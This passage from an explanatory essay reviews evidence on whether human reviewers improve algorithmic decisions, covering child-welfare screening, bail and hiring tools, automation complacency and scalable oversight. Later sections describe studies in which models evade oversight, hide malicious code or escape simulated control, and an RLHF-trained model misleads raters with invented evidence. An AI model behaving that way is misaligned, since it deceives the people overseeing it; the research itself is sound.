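One of the controversial tools in Green's survey is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania introduced in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home is high enough, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to override it. The county claimed that the tool had few unintended harmful effects because workers used their own discretion.

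A technical fault made it possible to test that claim. Some database queries returned zero when they should have found records, so the tool displayed wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared both versions with the workers' decisions. Their data contained 11,802 reports from the months before and after the tool's introduction.

Among children with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the workers investigated nearly 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If they had followed the tool blindly, they would have treated children with the same displayed score alike. They also investigated 66% of all the children marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

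De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the workers changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so the pattern is probably not the result of workers ignoring it. The workers still investigated about 45% of all reports, but among children whose corrected score called for a mandatory investigation, the share rose from 58% to 71%. They seem to have used the tool without depending on it.

The investigators' later decisions support this interpretation. After a visit, an investigator decides whether the family needs services. Among investigated children with displayed scores from 11 to 15, more than half of those with understated scores had families that later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

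This is the best evidence against the general claim that reviewers fail, but it has limits. The corrected score is only the tool's own estimate, so a decision that matches it isn't necessarily right. Many of the errors were small, and the workers still investigated most of the children marked by mistake. The study was also observational, so De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't isolate the causes of what they saw. They suggest that access to the original records helped the workers, as did having learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unclear whether workers hired later would do as well.

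Green acknowledges the study but contrasts it with a 2020 study by Kiani and colleagues, in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgements worse. The two results are compatible, because workers in Allegheny County could compare a faulty summary with better records, which isn't possible for every kind of error.

### Racial disparities in the same county

The tool may also have a bias unrelated to the fault. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues studied whether the workers reduced the racial disparities that the tool alone would have produced. After the county sent them corrected data, they published *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table uses the corrected data to show the share of children investigated in cases where workers had a choice.

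| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

When workers used the tool, the gap between their investigation rates for Black and white children was 10.8 percentage points smaller than it would have been if the tool alone had decided. Part of the difference arises because following the tool alone would have led to more investigations of children of both races. But the proportional gap was also smaller, with workers investigating Black children about 1.16 times as often as white children, compared with 1.36 times under the tool alone.

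The table also shows that the gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so the workers mostly prevented the tool from widening it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the tool made decisions more complex and left call screeners to reduce its bias. The workers improved on the tool, but that doesn't prove the county was right to introduce it.

Cheng and colleagues first reported that the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% versus 46.5%), but in the corrected data the workers were more accurate (50.4% versus 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. Accuracy is hard to define here because an investigation can change what happens to the child, and workers don't necessarily have the same aim as the tool. The finding on racial disparities is more secure because it hardly changed between the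 two analyses.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Both Allegheny studies examined decisions that had already been made. *Better Together?*, the child-protection experiment mentioned earlier, instead randomly assigned families to have a score of 1 to 20 shown to social workers or hidden from them. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five social workers in a Colorado county decided which reports to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children.

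The teams decided freely and looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could. Children in the group with scores went on to have 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant. The teams didn't investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores.

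The score summarised a family's history but left out the caller's new allegation, which the team heard. Under state law, the team had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and therefore a low score. A child with a long history might score 20 even if the new report didn't describe abuse or neglect. Discussion notes suggest the score led teams to think more about who had custody and what had changed in the family. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

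The trial directly tested only whether the algorithm helped workers. To compare the teams with the algorithm alone, the researchers calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that children only the workers chose to investigate would have been no worse off without an investigation. The teams with scores still did slightly better than this rule, but the difference could have been due to chance. The evidence on fairness was stronger in one respect. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the tool.

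### One judge, with and without a score

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the decisions of a judge alone, a judge with a risk score and the score alone. The randomised trial took place at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment, a formula based on age and criminal history, predicts whether the defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A further formula turns these predictions into a recommendation of bail or bond. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases and not in another 943.

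The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was visible, and the judge's decisions matched it in 69.9% of the cases where it was hidden. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, which suggests limited deference. The judge usually overrode visible recommendations to be more lenient, replacing cash bail with a signature bond in 162 of the 232 overrides.

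To find out whether the score improved the judge's decisions, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. If a judge requires bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. In each group, let *u* be the share of defendants who receive a bond and then reoffend, and *v* the share who receive one and don't. Let *q* be the share of all defendants who wouldn't reoffend if they received a bond. The judge wrongly requires bail from a share *q* − *v*, so the total error rate is *u* + *q* − *v*. Nobody can observe *q*, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so it cancels out when one error rate is subtracted from the other:

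(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *v*<sub>1</sub>) − (*u*<sub>0</sub> − *v*<sub>0</sub>),

where 1 stands for the group with the score and 0 for the group without it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate. They could estimate only a range for the error rate of the score alone, because it never decided a case by itself. Where the score recommended bail and the judge granted a bond, they could see how the defendant behaved. They lacked the outcome only in the 7% to 9% of cases where the judge was harsher than the score, and for these they allowed for every possible outcome. Even so, the score alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. Its main error was recommending bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

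In this court, then, replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions worse, and giving the judge the score brought no measurable gain. The researchers also found that a large language model classified defendants less accurately than the judge, but they tested it in 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

The ranking also depends on how one weighs the errors. The main comparison treats an unnecessary bail order and a missed offence as equally bad. Someone who thinks a violent crime is far worse than unnecessary bail would object less to the score's harshness. The trial involved only one judge, as *Better Together?* points out, and the analysis used interim data. The 2025 version of the paper, which a journal accepted that August, reports the same trial, so it is not a replication.

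More recent research doesn't settle whether the result holds elsewhere. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in courts, Dyevre (2026) concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Widespread rubber-stamping by judges is therefore unlikely, but a small average effect can include some judges who follow the score closely and others who ignore it. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of earlier pretrial tools largely to such differences between judges.

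### The average across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that people with an AI system did better on average than people alone, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. Critics of human review can cite this as evidence that organisations should choose either the person or the machine, but it doesn't mean that reviewers usually make a system worse. In Dane County, the judge did better than the score, so a judge who used the score could do better than the score alone but no better than a judge without it.

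### Where review helped

**Outside information.** A reviewer may have good reason to disagree with a system when she has information it couldn't take into account. The teams in Colorado heard allegations that weren't included in the score, and the workers in Allegheny County could read records that the faulty tool had missed. The judge in Dane County could consider more than the age and criminal history used in the score. Reviewers don't always use such information well, however. The American judges whose overrides widened racial gaps also had information that wasn't in the score.

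Gaube and colleagues note that whether reviewers catch errors depends partly on how easy the errors are to detect. If a tool wrongly reports that a family has no history, a worker can find the error by opening the family's file. A false facial recognition match is harder to spot because the software selects faces that look alike. The doctors and students who classified heart sounds had no such file to consult, and they missed many of the system's errors.

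Reviewers need some freedom to disagree with the tool, but they had it in both the successful and the unsuccessful cases. The London police could have rejected the matches they wrongly trusted. In Allegheny County, workers often overrode the tool even when they needed a supervisor's approval. The Colorado teams had to decide unanimously, so one person's doubt could start a discussion. Larger teams seemed to make fairer decisions, but the researchers didn't assign team sizes at random.

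None of these field studies varied how much time reviewers had, so they can't show how much time is enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure increased reliance on automated advice, and they consider it important that the workers had time to inspect the records. In Colorado, about a quarter of the discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, and much of the benefit appeared in those cases. An employer that allows a few seconds per case therefore can't cite these studies as evidence that its reviewers will catch errors.

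## Can a reviewer oversee a system more accurate than they are?

The workers in Allegheny County and Colorado could correct their tools partly because they had information the tools lacked. Reviewers face a harder task when the system is better than they are at the job. Suppose the account platform hires Omar, who decides 90% of accounts correctly when he works alone, to review software that decides 98% correctly. He can reduce errors only if he can tell which of his disagreements with the software to act on.

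### 116 disagreements

Assume at first that Omar and the software make errors independently, so that he is no more likely to be wrong about an account when the software is wrong too. With only two possible answers, "close" and "keep", they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. In 1,000 accounts, the average numbers are:

- software right and Omar wrong: 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.10 = 98
- Omar right and software wrong: 1,000 × 0.90 × 0.02 = 18

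The reviewer and the software disagree about 116 accounts, and the software is right about 98 of those. Both are wrong about another 2 accounts, and nobody notices because they agree.

If Omar follows his own judgement every time, he corrects 18 errors and introduces 98, so accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. Ruth also catches 18 errors but overturns only about 5 correct recommendations.

Omar could instead override the software only when he feels sure. Let *s* be the share of the 18 accounts in which he is right and feels sure, and *t* the share of the 98 in which he is wrong and feels sure. He corrects 18*s* errors and introduces 98*t*, so he improves the results only if

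*s*/*t* > 98/18 ≈ 5.4.

His overrides reduce errors only if he is more than 5.4 times as likely to feel certain when he is right as when he is wrong. If he feels sure about half of the 18 accounts where he is right and the system is wrong, and about one in 20 of the 98 where the reverse is true, he overrides about 14 recommendations, 9 of them correctly, and the errors fall from 20 to about 16. If he feels sure about one in five of the 98 instead, the errors rise to about 31.

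The figure of 5.4 is the software's odds of being right (49 to 1) divided by Omar's (9 to 1). If the developers raise the software's accuracy to 99.8%, its odds become 499 to 1 and the required ratio rises to about 55. These ratios treat both kinds of mistake as equally harmful. If a missed error did more than 5.4 times as much harm as a false override, Omar would be right to override the 98% accurate software whenever he disagreed with it.

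In practice, a reviewer's errors are rarely independent of the system's. If Omar failed on every account that the software got wrong, he would be wrong whenever they disagreed, and being more selective would not help. Automation bias can push a reviewer toward repeating the system's errors. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment cut radiologists' accuracy from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. A reviewer's accuracy when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how many of the system's errors she will catch. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people may also reject a correct recommendation because they don't understand it. This seems more likely the further a system's ability exceeds the reviewer's.

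### Judges who override a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether judges can tell when to override an algorithm's recommendation. It covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases.

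A judge may override an algorithm because she wants to release more people or because she ranks their risks differently. To isolate the second reason, the three economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking but was more lenient would do exactly as well as the algorithm on this measure.

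The outcomes of defendants whom a judge detained were missing, just as some outcomes were missing in the Dane County trial. But the court assigned judges almost at random to people arrested at the same time and place, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. Those judges' cases indicate how defendants with such scores behave in general. For scores at which no judge released everyone, Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the pattern across judges.

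At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random, as Tom does.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar defendants, so their agreement rates would not have distinguished them. They seem to have used information that the algorithm ignored differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

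This is strong evidence that a right to override can make decisions worse on average, even when a minority of reviewers use it well. Letting only the best judges override would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify them. The better judges also had similar experience to the others, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing of less than five minutes. The judge in the Dane County trial, who did better than the risk score, may have belonged to the skilled minority or learned more at the hearings. That trial also counted unnecessary bail as an error, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed.

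### Managers who override a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The median employee left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Because this turnover was expensive, the economists used time in the job as their main measure of a good hire.

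Introducing the test lengthened employees' stays by about 25%. The economists then counted exceptions among 445 managers, meaning cases where a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They calculated each manager's exception rate by dividing the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Employees' stays were about 6% shorter for each standard deviation increase in their manager's exception rate.

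The managers might have made more exceptions because their higher-rated applicants were unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues therefore examined applicants whom a manager passed over but hired in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They also stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, but that estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

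The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases in which the green applicant declined. The study compared managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it doesn't show that the exceptions made by the second group were mistakes, or that a company would do best to forbid all exceptions. At the companies that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. They caution that a manager's judgement may be more valuable in complex jobs or in teams.

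### When a person and a system did better together

Judges and managers may have unusual difficulty because nobody can be sure how a defendant or employee will turn out. The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* covers a wider range of tasks, with 370 results from 106 experiments. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, much as a reviewer does. The researchers expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the number of standard deviations between two averages.

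| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI system was better alone | −0.54 |

The person and system together were more accurate than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, but less accurate than the system alone when the system was stronger. One research team compared two tasks using the same experimental design, the same pool of participants and systems that were 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the system, 4 points below the system's own score. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the system. The meta-analysis suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.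 In terms of the earlier calculation, they have a higher ratio of *s* to *t*.

Combinations of a person and a system lost accuracy when people chose from a fixed list of options, as most reviewers do, but did relatively better when people created something, such as a text or an image.

The average loss varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears in a much larger update by the same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also included the AI system alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

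The update found larger gains where people and AI did separate parts of the task. But it doesn't clearly confirm that stronger people benefit from a weaker system, since the large improvements over people alone came where the AI was stronger. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The researchers included only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the systems covered are probably weaker than current ones.

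### Why a weaker reviewer may still help

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Someone who couldn't find the two prime factors of a 20-digit number can check proposed factors by multiplying them with a calculator. Similarly, Omar may be poor at finding stolen accounts among thousands, but he can call an owner and ask whether she changed her password. Checking is easier only when there is a quick test that a wrong answer would fail. Omar has no such test when the system finds no sign of fraud, because he would have to repeat the search to discover what it missed.

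A reviewer may also know facts that the system lacks. The skilled minority of bail judges seem to have benefited from such facts, but their colleagues had similar reports and used them badly. This advantage can be temporary. If Omar keeps correcting the software because he knows which accounts belong to museums, the platform can add a list of museums to its data and will then no longer need him for those accounts.

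Even a system that is more accurate overall may be worse at some kinds of cases. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 accounts post historical material, and the software gets 10 of them wrong while Omar would get only 5 wrong. If the platform gives him those 50 accounts and lets the software decide the rest, total errors fall from 20 to 15. He doesn't have to judge how certain he is, because the platform has chosen in advance which cases to rely on him for.

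Such groups are hard to identify before the errors do harm. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which human-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone on examples unlike its training data, although people often hope that a human will cope better with unfamiliar cases. Developers also tend to fix the errors that people notice most easily, so the remaining errors may be those that reviewers miss. If reviewers lose skill through lack of practice, they will outperform the system in even fewer cases.

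Finally, some disagreements are about values. Green observes that public policies often have ambiguous and conflicting goals, which officials balance according to individual circumstances. A reviewer who predicts less accurately than the software can still have a legitimate say in whether a housing office should give its last flat to the family that has waited longest or to the one in greatest danger, because more accurate predictions can't settle that choice.

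Omar's opinion about values isn't automatically better than the software developer's, and if ten reviewers each apply their own values, applicants will get different answers depending on who reads their files. A public body can reduce this problem by setting its priorities openly and leaving reviewers to deal with circumstances it didn't foresee. Reviewers can also mistake a factual error for a difference in values. The bail judges could not easily defend their overrides as differences in values, because the law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge at a sentencing hearing may weigh several aims, so it would be much harder to say that her overrides were mistakes.

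### Debates and critics

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let a weaker supervisor control a stronger system. In one such method, called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. Suppose one system tells Omar that an account glorifies a wartime regime, and the other replies that the account belongs to a museum and gives the museum's registration number. Omar can check the number in a minute, even though he might not have thought to look for one.

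Earlier studies by Khan, Kenton and their colleagues found that such exchanges can improve a judge's accuracy. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how the result changes as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which one model, the Guard, tries to stop another, the Houdini, from evading oversight. Each model received a separate Elo rating for each role. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the result of a match. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

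1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>).

The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them, which is the pattern supporters of debate hope for. On another set of questions, greater ability made little difference to either side. In a game about hidden malicious code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the Guards, mainly because stronger models more often wrote code that worked.

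Engels and colleagues also modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of three steps that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds about 51% of the time. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. The table gives the estimated success rates for the best number of steps when the gap in general ability is 400 points, which means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times out of 11.

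| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Even the result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge could get half of all two-sided debates right by tossing a coin. The figures are rough projections from simple games between models that have since been surpassed, and no human served as a Guard. The experiment also didn't test whether debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes.

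An AI critic is a simpler aid. It looks for flaws in another system's output and shows them to the reviewer, who decides whether they are real. Suppose a critic flags 80% of the platform's wrong recommendations and 5% of the sound ones, and Omar reviews only the flagged ones, which are 16 wrong recommendations and 49 sound ones. If he still judges 90% of them correctly, he corrects about 14 errors and introduces about 5, so the number of errors falls from 20 to between 10 and 11. The critic helps because it is 16 times as likely to flag a wrong recommendation as a sound one, and Omar was not that selective on his own.

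The calculation fails if the criticism is persuasive whether or not it is true. If Omar accepts all 16 genuine criticisms but also half of the mistaken ones, the platform ends up with about 28 or 29 errors, more than it would have had without him. A critic may also miss the same errors as the system it checks.

### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People rate a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model so that its answers receive higher predicted ratings. This process rewards correct answers only to the extent that people recognise them as correct.

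Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to find errors in a model's output. They recruited 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per question, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. Participants earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

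Training the model raised participants' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and type of reward, but barely increased the share of answers that were correct. In one version of the question task, participants accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Their judgements in that version were wrong 58.5% of the time after training. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have been wrong half the time.

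The trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but false. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that examines a model's internal activity. That method had found deliberately planted flaws almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on this model.

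If the account platform trains its software on Omar's approvals, the software may also learn to give explanations that convince him. His confidence would then be a worse guide to which recommendations are right, so he would need better judgment to be as effective a reviewer. The experiment shows that this can happen under fairly ordinary training, without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how often this happens in current systems, because the models were small, the time limits were strict and there were only two tasks. Participants with an hour per question might have caught many of the errors.

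Rewarding answers that pass an objective check, instead of answers that people like, protects the reviewer only against the errors the check covers. Wen and colleagues used such a check in their programming task. They had noticed that people typically tried only two or three simple tests on each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model produced more programs that participants approved, but hardly more that passed the full set of tests.

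### Machine-written proofs

Mathematics allows an unusually complete check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. It doesn't matter how long the proof is, who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds. If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms.

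The reviewer therefore doesn't need to be as good a mathematician as the system. A student who couldn't follow a 10,000-line proof can run the checker on it. The checker replaces the reviewer's competence only in deciding whether the proof is valid. It can't determine whether the formal theorem is the one people wanted to prove.

The twin prime conjecture shows how the two can come apart. Twin primes are pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, and the conjecture is that there are infinitely many. A correct formal version would be:

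For every number *n*, there is a number *p* greater than *n* such that *p* is prime and *p* + 2 is prime.

Suppose an AI system writes this instead:

For every number *n*, there is a number *p* greater than *n* such that if *p* is prime, then *p* + 2 is prime.

The second statement is easy to prove. For any *n*, we can choose an even number *p* larger than both *n* and 2. Since *p* isn't prime, the condition after "if" is false, which makes the whole "if" statement true in logic. The kernel would accept the proof, and a file named "twin prime conjecture" would contain a valid proof of a trivial statement.

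A reviewer can find this mistake by reading one line, but other mistakes are harder to see. The theorem may use a term that the system defined in an unusual way a few hundred lines earlier. Its assumptions may contradict each other, so that anything follows from them. Or the system may have added the hard part of the proof as a new axiom. The reviewer can use Lean to list the axioms that a proof uses, but she has to understand the definitions to know whether they match the usual ones.

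She can test a statement without understanding its proof, for example by trying small cases or checking that it implies known results. Two people can also write the theorem formally, working independently, and then ask the system to prove that their versions are equivalent. The kernel can verify that proof too. This would expose a slip that only one of them made, but not a misunderstanding they share.

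The remaining work still requires competence, but of a different kind. A specialist who knows exactly what a conjecture means may be able to review a proof that no human could have found, while a reviewer who doesn't understand the conjecture can confirm only that the file passes.

Few administrative decisions allow such a complete separation. A program can verify that a benefits office added a claimant's income correctly, but not that an informal loan from her sister should count as income. Software can prove to Omar that an account posted the same link 500 times in a day, but he still has to decide whether the platform's spam rule applies to a charity sharing the address of an earthquake shelter.

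## What does long reliable automation do to attention and skill?

Omar was a weaker judge of accounts than the software from his first day. Ruth was a good reviewer at first, but working with software that is nearly always right could make her worse in two ways. Her attention may fade within hours or weeks, so that she no longer looks closely at accounts she could still judge. Her skill may also decay over years, so that looking closely no longer helps. A colleague who joins after the software arrives may never acquire the skill.

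An organisation could tell inattention from lost skill by warning reviewers to expect errors. If the platform told its reviewers that tomorrow's batch contained 100 errors, those who had only stopped paying attention would start reading the files again and catch most of the errors, while those who had forgotten what a stolen account looks like would still miss them. Inattention can also lead to lost skill, because reviewers who stop reading the files get no practice.

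### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described these problems of attention and skill in industrial plants and cockpits, where an operator watches an automatic system and takes over if it fails. Designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify, so the operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks. These usually include the hardest one, handling situations that the automatic system can't.

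Automation also takes away the practice operators need to take over control. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. If he takes over and the readings swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own correction was wrong. He also needs more skill than usual, since something has probably already gone wrong.

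Operators' knowledge, like their skill, declines without regular use. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one, but a person who has to take over suddenly must act without it.

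Monitoring is also difficult, though it seems easier than taking over. The company installed the system because it does the job better than the operator, yet it asks the operator to check that the system works. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable. Omar has the same difficulty with the account software.

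*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument with little data, and parts of it apply only loosely to office work. Ruth has little need for fast, precise reactions, because an account doesn't swing out of control while she reads about it. The paper's points about knowledge and monitoring are more relevant to her, as is its conclusion that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators rarely have to intervene.

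Some operators seem to have understood the problem. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual control.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

Researchers began to measure fading attention in the 1940s. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev recounts how the psychologist Norman Mackworth tried to find out how long airborne radar operators should work. In Mackworth's Clock Test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and responded to its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

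Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's work, claims that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A 10% decline doesn't justify calling the task impossible. Experiments like Mackworth's also used signals that soon disappeared. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people who screen images can look at each one until they choose to move on. Ruth can likewise keep an account open for as long as her targets allow.

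Whether a system's reliability varies may matter more than how long someone has watched it. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) had 24 adults use a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while the computer monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, and participants had to deal with any the computer missed.

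For half of the participants, the computer caught the same number of malfunctions in every block, 14 for some and 9 for others. For the other half, the number alternated between 14 and 9. Participants with the alternating system soon detected more than 80% of the malfunctions that the computer missed, while those with the constant system continued to detect far fewer. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped correcting malfunctions altogether. Participants with the constant system then improved, but still detected fewer than the others.

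Participants with an unchanging system did about equally badly whether it missed 2 malfunctions per block or 7. This suggests that people become complacent because a system is predictable, even if it isn't very good. But each of these subgroups had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 participants. The difference in failure detection between constant and variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. But when watching the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Those who also had other tasks were evidently able to see the failures, but missed them because they were attending to something else. The participants in the 1992 report had been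 told to concentrate on steering and fuel, so neglecting the gauges was partly a reasonable response to their instructions.

### Rare errors

As a system improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects that roughly imitated X-rayed luggage. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed in an artificial baggage task quadrupled when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

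*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, making them much readier to answer that there was none. Their sensitivity, the signal detection term for the ability to distinguish targets from other objects, didn't reliably change. The analysis found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

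The true shift is probably smaller, since the larger studies found weaker effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data. The shift was larger when people were told after each answer whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback keeps reminding people how rare the targets are.

A higher threshold can be a sensible response to rare errors, but it is dangerous when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as with a bomb or a tumour.

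A raised threshold may also be only part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. Instructions or rewards might lower a reviewer's threshold, but they won't necessarily keep her mind from wandering.

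The effect also occurs in hospitals. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later examined the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12%.

Some kinds of error are much rarer than errors in general. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screened airport luggage. The Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

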